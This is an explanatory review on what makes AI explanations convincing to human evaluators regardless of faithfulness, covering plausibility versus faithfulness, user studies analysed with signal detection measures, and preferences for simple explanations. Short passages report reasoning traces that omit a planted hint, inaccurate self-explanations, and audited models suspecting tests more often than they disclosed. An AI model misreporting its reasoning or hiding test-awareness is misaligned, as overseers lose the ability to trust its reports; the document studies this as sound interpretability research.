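# What makes a model explanation convincing to human evaluators, whether or not it is accurate

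## What it means for a model explanation to be convincing or accurate

A machine learning model is a program that learns its behaviour from data. With most modern models, nobody can tell why the model produced an output by reading the program itself. An explanation is an attempt to supply those reasons. It may cover a single output, such as why the model refused a loan, or how one part of the model works, such as what a component responds to. The field that produces these explanations is called explainable AI or interpretability. Evaluators, the people who assess the explanations, include members of the public, paid online workers, doctors, judges and the researchers who build the methods.

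Evaluators often accept explanations that are empty, false about the model, or attached to a wrong answer. Finding out why requires separating two meanings of "accurate", because evidence about one is easy to mistake for evidence about the other.

### The explanations that evaluators see

Feature attribution scores each part of the input by how much it contributed to the output. For a model that sorts film reviews into favourable and unfavourable, it might put most of the weight for an unfavourable verdict on the word "tedious". LIME and SHAP are the best-known methods. LIME makes many slightly altered copies of the input, records how the model's output changes, and fits a much simpler model to the results. The simple model's weights are the explanation. SHAP divides the whole difference between this output and the model's average output among the features. For images, the result is usually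 shown as a saliency map, a heat map laid over the picture. These methods approximate a complex model with something simpler and can disagree with one another, as Baer, Zhang and colleagues note in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026), and users cannot verify the explanation they are given.

A self-explanation is a language model's own account of why it gave an answer. When a user asks Anthropic's model Claude how it added two numbers, Claude describes the school method of carrying the 1. But Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that one pathway inside the model estimates the rough size of the sum while another works out the last digit. Claude's explanation is therefore inaccurate, even though its sum is correct. *From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) argues that this mismatch is unsurprising, because a language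 model produces its explanation by the same process as its answer and has no separate access to how it reached that answer.

A reasoning trace, or chain of thought, is the text that a language model generates before its answer. For a question about a train journey, the model might write out the distance and speed and do a division before giving an arrival time. Because the answer can depend on the trace, the trace looks like better evidence of how the model reached the answer than an explanation written afterwards. But it is not a complete record. *Reasoning for No Reason* reports that, in work by Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic, traces often left out a planted hint that swayed the answer.

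Researchers also use verbal descriptions of a model's internal parts, such as a neuron (one of the model's many small computing units) or a feature (a pattern of activity across many units). In 2023, OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* presented descriptions, written by GPT-4, of all 307,200 neurons in the older model GPT-2. A description might read "responds to full stops". OpenAI pointed out that such a label doesn't specify the neuron's function, which could be to prepare a capital letter for the next word or to count sentences.

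A newer method, the natural language autoencoder, describes a model's whole internal state at one moment in words. One copy of the model turns the state into text, a second copy tries to rebuild the state from that text alone, and training rewards text that allows a close reconstruction. In an example from Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), Claude is completing a couplet, and the text indicates that Claude already plans to end on "rabbit". The output is ordinary English, so it is far easier to read than a table of numbers. But *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) stresses that reconstruction does not by itself require readable text; other parts of the training procedure keep the English fluent. The clarity of a description is therefore little evidence that it is true.

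### Plausibility and faithfulness

The standard vocabulary comes from *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020). Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people. Faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the reasoning process that produced the model's output. An explanation can have either property without the other. Suppose a developer trains a separate text generator on human-written explanations and attaches it to a model. The generator will learn to produce similar text, but nothing in its training requires that text to reflect what the model did.

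Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate the danger with a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation, and believes the explanation shows how the model actually reached that prediction. They suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case here, because an implausible one would at least make the judge suspicious.

They also hold that people should play no part in judging faithfulness, because evaluators who understood the model well enough to tell a true explanation from a false one would not need the explanation. An evaluator can report only whether the explanation seems right, which is a judgment of plausibility. For the same reason, they reject comparison with "gold" explanations written by people. Such a comparison favors explanations that resemble what the model should have done, but explanations are needed for a model's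 mistakes as much as for its successes. A faithful explanation of a mistake will often look bad because the model's reasoning was bad.

Terminology in this literature is inconsistent. Plausibility is also called "persuasiveness", and faithfulness is also called "fidelity". Baer and colleagues call faithfulness "correctness", which is easily confused with the correctness of the model's answer. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) notes that "faithfulness" often has a different meaning in research on hallucination (language models making things up), where it refers to whether the output agrees with the user's input.

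Faithfulness comes in degrees. An explanation is shorter than the process it describes, so it loses something, and Jacovi and Goldberg expect that a critic will always be able to find some input on which a given method fails. They prefer to ask whether a method is faithful enough for a particular model, task or range of inputs. That seems the right standard, and it is a reason to avoid both blanket dismissal and blanket trust. Self-explanations have faults, but they carry some real information. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) bases this claim on the fact that they help an observer predict what the model will do on related inputs.

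Herman (2017), in *The Promise and Peril of Human Evaluation for Model Interpretability*, makes a related distinction between two strategies for producing explanations. A descriptive strategy aims for the closest match to the model that a given form of explanation allows. A persuasive strategy accepts a looser match to suit the reader's preferences, knowledge or capacity. A persuasive explanation need not be dishonest. Herman's example is a decision tree (a chart of yes-or-no questions) that a researcher cuts from 40 levels to 10 so that a person can follow it. The boundary is blurry even in Herman's terms, because "a tree of at most 10 levels" can count as a form of explanation in its own right, and the most faithful tree of that size would then be descriptive. The distinction is still useful because it makes explicit that somebody decided how much accuracy about the model to give up for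 the reader's sake. Herman also worries that researchers who score explanations by human ratings will give up accuracy in this way without noticing.

### Two kinds of accuracy

Suppose a lender's model rejects an applicant because of their postcode, but the explanation given to the applicant cites low income. The applicant's income is on the low side, so the explanation fits the application, but it is unfaithful because income played no part in the decision.

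Whether the rejection was correct is a separate question. Suppose the model is meant to reject people who would fail to repay and accept everyone else. Then the rejection was correct only if the applicant would have defaulted. (This leaves aside whether a lender may use postcodes, since a rejection can be correct as a forecast and still be unlawful discrimination.) The lender's stated reason can be true or false whether or not the rejection was correct, so there are four cases.

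| Reason given | Would the applicant have defaulted? | What a reader could wrongly conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Postcode (faithful) | Yes, so the rejection is right | A postcode is a silly reason, so the rejection must be a mistake. |
| Postcode (faithful) | No, so the rejection is wrong | The lender is open about its reasons, so the rejection must be sound. |
| Income (unfaithful) | Yes, so the rejection is right | The model goes by income, so a well-paid neighbour would get the loan. |
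| Income (unfaithful) | No, so the rejection is wrong | The applicant earns too little to repay, and a pay rise would change the outcome. |

When an explanation gives the model's true reason and the forecast is right, the harm is needless distrust. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (2025) warns that explanations that conflict with people's own understanding of a problem can put them off a system that would have helped them. A true explanation can be most useful when the forecast is wrong, provided that the reader does not take its honesty as a sign that the model is competent. For example, an applicant who knows that the postcode decided the outcome has something definite to dispute.

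A false reason paired with a correct forecast is probably the hardest combination to detect. The applicant would have defaulted, the reason sounds sensible, and a lender that checks only its repayment records will see no problem. The error shows up when someone with a good salary and the same postcode applies. When the reason and the forecast are both wrong, the applicant loses the loan and cannot effectively contest the decision, because arguments about income don't address what drove it.

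US and EU law both require explanations of credit decisions to be faithful. The CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, official commentary from the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau on notices of refused credit, requires the stated reasons to "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". A creditor must give the real reason even if the applicant may not see how it relates to creditworthiness, as with the age of a car. A plausible but false reason would break the rule. According to *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a press release from the Court of Justice of the European Union on an Austrian case about a €10-a-month phone contract, the company must describe "the procedure and principles actually applied" in a way that lets the person understand which data it used and how. Handing over the algorithm would be faithful enough, but the court did not accept it as an intelligible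 explanation.

### What experiments usually vary

Most experiments on how people respond to explanations vary whether the model's answer is right, but few vary whether the explanation is faithful, largely for practical reasons. Researchers can vary correctness if they have questions with known answers and a supply of model errors, but to vary faithfulness they have to know what drove the output, which nobody knows exactly for a trained model. The available measures are proxies that rest on different assumptions, as *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) explains, and their results can differ from one task or model to the next.

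The field mainly judges people's use of AI advice by "appropriate reliance", which means following the advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies of this measure. Researchers can apply it without testing whether any explanation was true of the model. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) splits its results by whether the AI's advice was right. *Credit where credit is due* (Belton, Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues, 2025), a research note from the UK's Financial Conduct Authority, does the same. Its participants accepted or challenged credit decisions, some of which rested on wrong data or flawed logic. The researchers varied the kind of explanation but not whether it was true of the algorithm.

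Baer and colleagues could point to only three earlier studies that directly manipulated whether the explanation was true. They were not conducting a systematic review, so the counts of three and 22 are not a measured ratio. All three studies compared right explanations with wrong ones, with nothing in between. They measured how well the person and the AI performed together, which doesn't show whether anyone understood the model. It is also unclear whether they varied faithfulness in the strict sense. In the study by Morrison and colleagues, people identified birds, and a wrong explanation was one that did not fit the picture. A careful viewer can catch that error by looking at the bird. But the loan explanation that cites income is false only about the model, so an evaluator can't detect the error by studying the application form.

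A result about one kind of accuracy therefore does not necessarily apply to the other. An experiment may find that explanations lead people to accept more wrong answers even though every explanation was faithful. Explanations can also improve people's decisions without being faithful, as Jacovi and Goldberg show with an invented case. Their system highlights random content words when the model's answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon trust the highlights that looked sensible and reject the others, and so make better decisions, even though the highlights would have nothing to do with how the model reached its answers.

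### Why overseers need to know which accuracy they have

A loan officer who signs off individual decisions mainly needs to know whether each answer is right, and could get some use even from Jacovi and Goldberg's absurd highlighter. The highlighter would not help an auditor who has to find out whether the lender's model discriminates by neighbourhood, because the auditor needs to know what the model bases its decisions on, including in cases that have not come up yet. A convincing explanation that cites income would lead the auditor to stop before checking whether the model also uses neighbourhood.

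Herrewijnen and colleagues propose that decision-makers treat self-explanations as arguments to weigh, whatever process produced them, but they also maintain that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation. These positions are consistent only if they apply to different tasks. A doctor weighing a diagnosis can use a good argument from any source, but someone contesting an automated decision, or a developer repairing the model behind it, needs to know the actual grounds for the decision.

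Companies that build the most capable models already face this problem. Anthropic used natural language autoencoders to audit Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview before release, and the resulting descriptions suggested that the models suspected they were being tested more often than they disclosed. But the descriptions sometimes include invented details. One referred to a phrase about a white jacket that appeared nowhere in what the model had read. An auditor can catch that error by checking the transcript, but can't check a claim about what the model privately suspected in the same way. Anthropic's researchers therefore give more weight to recurring themes than to any single claim, and look for support from independent methods before they fully trust a finding.

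## How explanations change acceptance of right and wrong answers

An explanation can make people more willing to accept a model's answer, whether or not it is right, and it can make them better at telling right answers from wrong ones. If the model is usually right, both effects make people agree with it more often. An experiment that measures only overall agreement therefore cannot distinguish the two effects, so researchers have to count acceptances of right and wrong answers separately.

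Studies of acceptance measure reliance, which means acting on the model's output. Visser, Peters and colleagues (2023), in *Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI*, distinguish reliance from trust, which is an attitude, and name two failures of appropriate reliance: overtrust (relying on a wrong output) and disuse (ignoring a right one). Making people warier in general reduces overtrust but increases disuse. Visser and colleagues argue that people need to be able to spot reasons not to rely on a particular output.

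The experiments on this question vary answer correctness, not faithfulness, and in several of them a person or a second model wrote the explanation.

### How to separate persuasion from information

Signal detection theory quantifies the distinction. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (2026) explains that the theory comes from psychophysics, where researchers use it to study perceptual decisions under uncertainty. For example, a listener might have to report whether a faint tone was present. Paying the listener more for each tone detected will produce more "yes" responses, including more on silent trials, but it won't improve the listener's hearing.

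With model explanations, the evaluator's task is to accept or reject each answer. The hit rate H is the share of right answers that the evaluator accepts. The false alarm rate F is the share of wrong answers that the evaluator accepts. Two measures follow from them:

- Sensitivity: d' = z(H) − z(F)
- Criterion: c = −(z(H) + z(F)) / 2

The function z turns a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1. A d' of zero means the evaluator accepts wrong answers as often as right ones. A negative c means the evaluator leans towards judging answers correct, and a positive c means the evaluator leans towards judging them incorrect.

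Suppose an evaluator working without explanations accepts 50% of right answers and 16% of wrong ones. That gives a d' of 1 and a c of 0.5. With explanations, the same evaluator accepts 84% of right answers and 50% of wrong ones. The d' is still 1, but c has dropped to −0.5, so the evaluator accepts answers more readily but is no better at telling right ones from wrong ones. If half of the answers are right, the evaluator judges 67% of them correctly either way, because the gain on right answers cancels the loss on wrong ones.

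The gain and loss cancel only because the model is right half the time. If it were right 90% of the time, the explanations would raise the evaluator's score from 53% to 81% without making the evaluator any better at telling right answers from wrong ones. An explanation that only persuades can therefore look helpful when measured by the evaluator's overall accuracy.

Another measure, false trust, is the share of accepted answers that are wrong. When half of the answers are wrong, it equals F / (H + F). In the example, it rises from 24% to 37% when the explanations appear, although the evaluator is no worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. If the model were right 90% of the time instead of half the time, the 37% would be 6%. False trust is useful to know, but it combines the evaluator's skill, their readiness to accept answers, and the model's accuracy.

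### Exam problems that participants could not check

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, compared the kinds of explanation that language model users now see. They wanted people who could follow an explanation but not verify the answer, so they recruited high-school graduates and gave them mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from the entrance exam for the Indian Institutes of Technology. Each participant judged eight answers from the reasoning model DeepSeek R1, four right and four wrong, and earned 25 cents for each correct judgment.

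One of five groups of 25 people saw only the problem and the answer. Each of the other groups also saw either the full reasoning trace, a summary of it, a one-sided explanation of why the answer was right, or a pair of arguments for and against the answer. A different model, DeepSeek V3, wrote the one-sided explanations and the paired arguments after the answers had been produced.

The hit rates and false trust rates in this table come from the paper. The false alarm rates follow from the paper's hit rates and accuracy figures, and d' and c were calculated for this report.

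| What participants saw | Right answers accepted (H) | Wrong answers accepted (F) | d' | c | False trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 61% | 53% | 0.19 | −0.18 | 47.3% |
| Summary of the trace | 65% | 52% | 0.32 | −0.21 | 43.6% |
| One-sided explanation | 75% | 58% | 0.46 | −0.44 | 43.9% |
| Reasoning trace | 76% | 55% | 0.58 | −0.42 | 41.9% |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% | 0.54 | −0.19 | 40.9% |

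The figures from Palod and colleagues support only half of their conclusion that traces and one-sided explanations are "persuasive but not informative". Both kinds of explanation were persuasive, moving the criterion from about −0.2 to below −0.4. But sensitivity was also higher with either of them than with the answer alone, and highest of all with traces. A second set of rates in the paper, which differs slightly from the set used here, shows this more clearly for traces. Participants accepted 54.2% of wrong answers when they saw the answer alone and 54.0% when they also saw the trace, while their acceptance of right answers rose from 60.4% to 75.0%.

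False trust was also highest in the group that saw no explanation, although the paper's introduction says that traces and one-sided explanations increased false trust. Palod and colleagues attribute this to participants' limited knowledge, which left them unable to judge an answer on its own. That is probably correct, but it implies that the explanations gave the other groups some basis for judging the answers.

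The study also does not prove that traces inform people. With about 100 right and 100 wrong answers per group, each d' has a margin of error of roughly ±0.36. Two groups would have to differ by more than about 0.5 for the difference to be distinguishable from chance, and the largest difference in the table is under 0.4. The paper's significance tests compare every other group with the one that saw arguments for and against, so none of them tests whether traces or one-sided explanations changed anything relative to the answer alone.

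Two differences in people's judgments were statistically significant. People were less accurate when they saw the answer alone than when they saw the paired arguments (odds ratio 0.72, p = .032). When the AI was wrong, the odds that people accepted its answer were 1.73 times as high with a one-sided explanation as with the paired arguments (p = .017). Results with the trace did not differ significantly from those with the paired arguments on either measure.

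Participants made the same share of correct judgments, 60.4%, with the trace as with the paired arguments, but those who read traces accepted more right answers and more wrong ones. Which format is better depends on whether accepting a wrong answer does more harm than rejecting a right one. Palod and colleagues report a combined score that penalises wrong acceptances more heavily, with .606 for the paired arguments and .589 for the trace. But their formula, applied to their own figures for the trace, gives .608, which removes the paired arguments' lead.

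The results also varied with whether participants thought they could solve the problem. Before seeing each answer, they said whether they knew the solution, might find it given time, or could not solve the problem. Those who said they knew the solution did best with the answer alone, judging 80% of answers correctly, compared with 64% with the trace and 62% with the paired arguments. Those who said they might find it did best with the paired arguments, judging 64% correctly, compared with 47% with the answer alone.

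People who could not solve the problem judged answers most accurately with the trace (59%), which also produced the lowest false trust (44%). It did slightly better than the paired arguments that Palod and colleagues favour for such users. The one-sided explanation barely helped this group, who judged 51% of answers correctly with it, and more than half of the answers they accepted were wrong. These subgroups are small, though, and a larger study could easily rank the explanation types differently.

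Participants also reported whether the explanation had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. They said yes for 83% of the one-sided explanations, which another model had written afterwards, but for only 56.5% of the traces, which R1 had produced before answering. When participants found a trace helpful, they accepted 87% of the answers and judged 56% correctly. When they did not, they accepted 36% and judged 67% correctly. Most of the answers that came with unhelpful traces were wrong. Traces may therefore have informed people partly because they were harder to follow when R1 had difficulty with the question.

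### Larger experiments

Larger experiments give firmer evidence that explanations persuade. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) reports studies with 1,626 people on three tasks. Participants judged whether beer reviews or book reviews were favourable, or answered logic questions from the LSAT, the American law-school admission test. The researchers chose examples on which the AI was about as accurate as an unaided person, so that copying the AI was not the best strategy. Every assisted group saw the AI's recommendation and its stated confidence. Some groups also saw an explanation, either highlighted words in the reviews or short written arguments for the LSAT questions.

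On the beer reviews, people who saw the AI's recommendation and confidence score were 89% accurate, compared with 84% for the AI alone and 82% for unaided people. People who also saw an explanation of the recommended answer were 88% accurate. Although explanations barely changed average accuracy on the beer reviews, on both those and the LSAT questions they improved people's accuracy when the AI was right and reduced it when the AI was wrong.

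The book reviews were an exception. The explanations there raised accuracy on the AI's mistakes by 5%. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most of those mistakes were easy to see, and that participants who noticed them learned to rely on the AI less.

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, found a similar effect with language models. They gave 308 people factual questions, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil, along with answers from a fictional assistant that was right half of the time. The answers came with or without an explanation, and with or without links to sources. Explanations raised agreement with right answers from 67.2% to 78.2%, and with wrong answers from 78.2% to 82.8%. Participants rated the quality of the justification at 5.5 out of 7 whether the answer was right or wrong.

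Kim and colleagues had picked questions that most people in a pilot group got wrong, so participants who saw only the bare answers agreed with wrong ones more often than right ones. The same calculation as before therefore gives a negative d' of −0.33 for bare answers. It was −0.17 with an explanation, 0.15 with sources alone and 0.10 with both. The criterion moved from −0.61 to −0.86 with an explanation and to −0.55 with sources alone. Explanations mostly made people more willing to agree, while sources mostly helped them tell right answers from wrong ones.

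The sources had this effect even though 189 of the 308 participants never opened one. When the assistant was wrong, participants reached the right answer 37.0% of the time if they opened a link and 24.2% if they did not. All the links were real and mostly accurate, which users cannot count on in practice. Adding an explanation to the sources brought agreement with wrong answers back up, from 68.2% to 76.9%.

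Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. For example, the explanation for the Brazil question supported "yes" but gave population figures that imply "no" (about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent). People agreed with 69.7% of the answers that came with contradictory explanations, compared with 83.3% of those with consistent ones. The contradictions seem to have reduced agreement, but people still usually accepted the wrong answer. Kim and colleagues did not plant the contradictions, so other differences between the questions may explain some of the gap.

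If explanations work by persuasion, more persuasive ones should presumably have a stronger effect. Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, tested this with 320 people. Half predicted whether a person's income exceeded a threshold, and the other half whether a student would pass a course. Each participant saw the relevant facts and a prediction from GPT-4o, which was right in about 70% of cases. The prediction came alone or with a neutral, somewhat persuasive or extremely persuasive explanation.

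Marusich and colleagues preregistered the hypotheses that more persuasive explanations would increase reliance and reduce accuracy. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the four conditions. Reliance did, but only neutral explanations clearly increased it compared with showing the prediction alone (p = .03). The increase was marginal for somewhat persuasive explanations, and reliance tapered off with extremely persuasive ones, perhaps because participants found the overblown language unconvincing.

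When a model is right about 70% of the time, people who follow it more often should normally become more accurate. Accuracy stayed flat, which suggests that much of the additional reliance was misplaced. When Marusich and colleagues separated right from wrong predictions, they found that reliance on wrong predictions had risen as much as reliance on right ones, and in some cases more. They had not planned this analysis in advance, so it is weaker evidence than the overall results on reliance and accuracy.

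Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, measured sensitivity (d') and criterion (c) directly. Their 290 participants looked at sets of 16 words and judged whether a given theme was present, some with help from GPT-4 outputs that were right 70% of the time. Compared with working alone, receiving a recommendation lowered c by 0.19, and receiving one with an explanation lowered it by 0.34. Neither sensitivity nor overall accuracy changed significantly, so a standard comparison of scores would not have revealed the shift. Participants who knew more about the task had higher sensitivity, but their criterion did not differ.

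Benk and Miller counted a hit when a participant found a theme that was really there, whatever the AI had recommended, so their criterion (c) differs slightly from the one used above. A lower c means that people needed less evidence to report a theme, which is related to, but not the same as, accepting the AI's answers more readily.

### When explanations helped people catch errors

Some explanations make people better at spotting mistakes. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave 80 people ten LSAT questions each, along with ChatGPT-5's answers, six of which were right. People who saw only the answers agreed with 62.5% of the right ones and replaced 27.5% of the wrong ones with the correct choice. Among people who also saw the model's explanations, the figures were 89.2% and 47.5%. This group scored 72.5% overall and was the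 only one to beat the model's 60%. However, each group had only 20 people, and even the best group left more than half of the model's errors uncorrected.

Bansal and colleagues also used LSAT questions, yet their explanations made people worse at handling the AI's mistakes. The difference may come from how the two teams obtained explanations. In the Bansal study, a researcher wrote a logical-sounding argument for each wrong option, matching the arguments for right options in tone and length. In the study by Cohen and colleagues, ChatGPT-5 generated arguments for its own wrong answers, and the weak points may have been easier to see. Cohen and colleagues also tried the expert-written explanations from the earlier study, and people corrected fewer errors with them (36.2%) than with the model's.

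Explanations did not improve accuracy on visual puzzles in which the solver has to infer the missing panel of a pattern. Cohen and colleagues had 27 people answer each puzzle alone, then again after seeing the AI's answer, and once more after seeing an explanation. Accuracy was 37.0% alone, 49.8% with the AI's answer, and 48.8% with the explanation. Confidence rose only after people saw the explanation. In a separate study of 100 people, those who read language-model explanations corrected 16.2% of the AI's errors, the lowest rate for any form of support, although the differences were not statistically significant. People probably find it easier to compare a verbal argument with a verbal question than to match a paragraph of text to a grid of shapes.

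*Not Too Short, Not Too Long* (2026) found that people detected errors more accurately when a language model's explanation was correct and internally consistent, but that incorrect explanations often led readers to adopt the same errors. Explanations can therefore help people on average but harm them in the cases where they most need help.

*Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) measured how much wrong explanations mislead people. In the study, 80 crowdworkers checked claims that other people had written to be hard to verify. Reading ChatGPT's explanations raised their accuracy from 59% to 74%. But when the explanation reached the wrong verdict, accuracy was 35%, compared with 49% for people who had no help. ChatGPT's verdicts were right 78% of the time, so people reading the explanations would have scored higher by accepting every verdict.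 People who read retrieved Wikipedia passages instead were 73% accurate overall and 54% accurate on the claims ChatGPT got wrong, but they took about two and a half minutes per claim, compared with about one minute for people reading explanations.

Effort may explain some of this uneven record. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) argues that an explanation's effect depends on how much effort it takes to use, compared with doing the task unaided. In most earlier experiments, the two took nearly equal effort, so participants had little reason to engage with the explanation.

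### Arguing both sides

If one-sided explanations mainly persuade, an obvious remedy is to present the case against the answer too. There is reasonably good evidence that this makes people more cautious, but weaker evidence that it makes them better at judging whether the answer is right.

Bansal and colleagues first tried having the AI explain its two most likely answers instead of one. In their pilot study, people followed wrong recommendations less often, but the explanations were less useful when the AI was right. They then built an adaptive version that added the second explanation only when the AI's confidence was low. People agreed with the AI less often in those cases, but their overall accuracy did not improve significantly. This may be partly because doubting an answer is not enough to find the right one, especially when there are several options.

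Counter-arguments can also be poor, because a model that has to argue against a correct answer must find something to object to. When Si and colleagues had ChatGPT argue both for and against each claim, it argued against the true claim that Neptune has more than 13 moons by citing the planet's 14 known moons. Seeing both sides made people rely less on wrong explanations, but they were no more accurate than people who just read the Wikipedia passages. In Palod and colleagues' published example, the case against a correct solution lists mistakes someone could have made, such as forgetting a factor of one half, but identifies no actual error. Such objections might make people more cautious about any answer.

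Presenting arguments for both sides may do little to improve readers' accuracy when they have nothing to check the arguments against. *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022) tested people who had not read the passage the questions were about, and found that arguments for opposing answers had little to no effect on their accuracy.

Showing people two candidate answers can also help them more when the model is right than when it is wrong. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) examined 122 questions on which confidence was low. Seeing the model's top two answers raised people's accuracy on questions the model got right but brought no meaningful gain on those it got wrong. The study did not find this difference when people worked on smaller parts of a question without seeing the model's answer.

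Discussion has had better results than a fixed pair of arguments. In *Towards Human-AI Deliberation* (2024), people formed their own view and then discussed their disagreements with the AI. They accepted fewer wrong suggestions without rejecting more of the right ones, the pattern that higher sensitivity would produce. The comparison group had also committed to a view before seeing the AI's advice and explanation, so that step alone does not explain the improvement.

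## Preferences for simple, broad and mechanistic explanations

Comparing people who saw an explanation with people who did not can show that explanations persuade, but not which features make them persuasive. Some of those features are not specific to machine learning. People have general preferences about explanations, whether they concern a rash, a broken clock or a refused loan.

In *Inference to the Best Explanation*, the philosopher Peter Lipton distinguished the likeliest explanation, which the evidence best supports, from the loveliest, which would provide the most understanding if it were true. Lipton's example of a likely but unlovely explanation is that opium puts people to sleep because of its "dormitive powers", which is almost certainly true but doesn't help anyone understand how opium works. Some conspiracy theories are unlikely but lovely, because they would make sense of a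 great deal if they were true.

A model explanation's likeliness is the probability that it is faithful, and its loveliness is one source of its plausibility. Lipton argued that people use loveliness as a guide to likeliness, and that this is often reasonable because they seldom know the probabilities. He also took seriously the objection that there is no reason to expect the actual world to be the one that is loveliest to explain. He called this Voltaire's objection, after the satirist who mocked the idea that ours is the best of all possible worlds.

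### Why one cause appeals more than two

In *Simplicity and probability in causal explanation*, Lombrozo (2007) tested how people weigh simplicity against probability, using invented diseases so that participants could not rely on medical knowledge. Participants played a doctor treating an alien with two symptoms. One disease always caused both symptoms, while two other diseases each caused a different one. Participants chose the most satisfying explanation. When they knew nothing about how common the diseases were, 96% chose the single disease, which is sensible if all three are about equally rare.

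In the next experiment, 144 students also learned how many of Zorg's 750 aliens had each disease. Even when the pair of diseases was ten times as likely as the single disease, 39% chose the single disease. Lombrozo estimated that the students as a group acted as if they had first considered the simpler explanation about four times as likely as the complex one (95% confidence interval 2.3 to 6), then adjusted roughly correctly for the disease frequencies.

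Suppose that one disease affects 1% of people and causes both of a patient's symptoms. Two other diseases cause one symptom each, affect 20% of people each, and occur independently. Among 10,000 people, 100 have the first disease and 400 have both of the others, so the pair is four times as likely. The single disease is still the more satisfying explanation, because it accounts for both symptoms. A fourfold head start for the simpler explanation would cancel the pair's advantage, so Lombrozo's estimate implies that about half of people would choose the single disease, even though it is less likely.

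Some preference for one cause over two is correct, because two things have to go wrong instead of one. Multiplying 20% by 20% already accounts for this, so an additional factor of four penalises the pair twice.

People seem to prefer the simpler explanation partly because they can't easily work out the probability of having both diseases, and apparently use simplicity as a substitute. When the pair was one and a half times as likely as the single disease, 61% chose the single disease. That fell to 17% when Lombrozo stated how many aliens had both of the other diseases. When she asked for the "most likely" explanation instead of the "most satisfying" one, 46% chose the single disease, which was not significantly different from 61%.

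Choosing an explanation may also have affected how people remembered the evidence. In another experiment, participants saw test results for individual aliens and later estimated how common each disease was. When the pair of diseases was ten times as likely as the single disease, those who had chosen the single disease estimated its frequency at 29% on average, while those who had chosen the pair estimated it at 10%. The true figure was about 7%. The difference between these estimates was not statistically significant by itself, but it was when Lombrozo included results from participants for whom the pair was twice as likely.

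In *Inside Ockham's Razor*, Vrantsidis and Lombrozo traced part of the bias towards simple explanations to people giving too little weight to the causes an explanation rules out. Their participants considered antique clocks that ran slow and skipped hours. Misplaced spring-plugs would cause both problems, while worn gears and a winding malfunction would cause one each. If each fault occurs independently in 80% of clocks, 3.2% of clocks have only misplaced spring-plugs, while 12.8% have only the other two faults. The simpler explanation is less likely because it requires two common faults to be absent. Participants favoured it more than the probabilities justified, even though the wording stated which faults were absent. The bias shrank when the researchers made the absence of those faults matter more to the story.

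### Breadth and mechanism

People also prefer an explanation that accounts for more of the facts. Van Overwalle calls this principle breadth in a critique of work by the psychologists Stephen Read and Amy Marcus-Newhall. Their 1993 study described a woman who felt tired, had gained weight and had an upset stomach. Pregnancy would explain all three, while mononucleosis would explain only the tiredness. Participants also rated pregnancy above a combination of mononucleosis, a lack of exercise and a stomach virus, which explains the same facts with three causes.

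Lombrozo pointed out that this second result need not reflect a preference for simplicity, because three separate misfortunes are usually less likely than one pregnancy. Participants also estimated that pregnancy, the explanation they preferred, was the most likely one.

People's preference for broad explanations applies mainly to facts they already have. Wojtowicz and DeDeo (2020), in *From Probability to Consilience*, discuss an experiment about why a woman called Lois painted her nails in the shower. People tended to prefer the explanation that she feared spilling polish on an antique rug over the explanation that she was obsessive-compulsive, which would also predict many other habits that nobody had observed.

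Explanations are also more satisfying when people are given a mechanism, meaning the steps that lead from cause to effect. In *Explanations and Causal Judgments Are Differentially Sensitive to Covariation and Mechanism Information*, Vasil and Lombrozo (2022) told people about surveys that linked unlikely pairs of facts, such as raising twins and noticing an approaching tsunami early. Some participants rated how strongly one thing caused the other, while others rated explanations such as "because they are raising twins". The researchers varied how closely the two facts went together and whether participants read a possible mechanism, such as that parents of twins get used to spotting small differences, which helps them notice subtle changes in the environment.

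In the third of five experiments, the mechanism raised explanation ratings by 1.04 points on a nine-point scale and causal ratings by 0.44. Two later experiments also found a larger effect on explanation ratings than on causal ratings. An earlier experiment found a difference in the same direction, but it was not statistically significant.

Participants knew only that the survey's designers had thought of the mechanism beforehand, and had no evidence that it was real. Even a vaguer version, in which raising twins somehow changes how people process patterns, raised explanation ratings in two of the three experiments that included it. But evidence still mattered more than the proposed mechanism. In the third experiment, a perfect association between the two facts raised ratings by about three points compared with no association.

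People have good reason to value mechanisms, because a true mechanism indicates which new cases will turn out the same way. Vasil and Lombrozo asked whether an expert at spotting forged paintings would also be quick to notice a tsunami. A strong association between twins and tsunamis did not help people extend the finding to such a different case, but the mechanism did. A false mechanism will probably do the most harm in unfamiliar cases, where people have little other information.

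### When people prefer more causes

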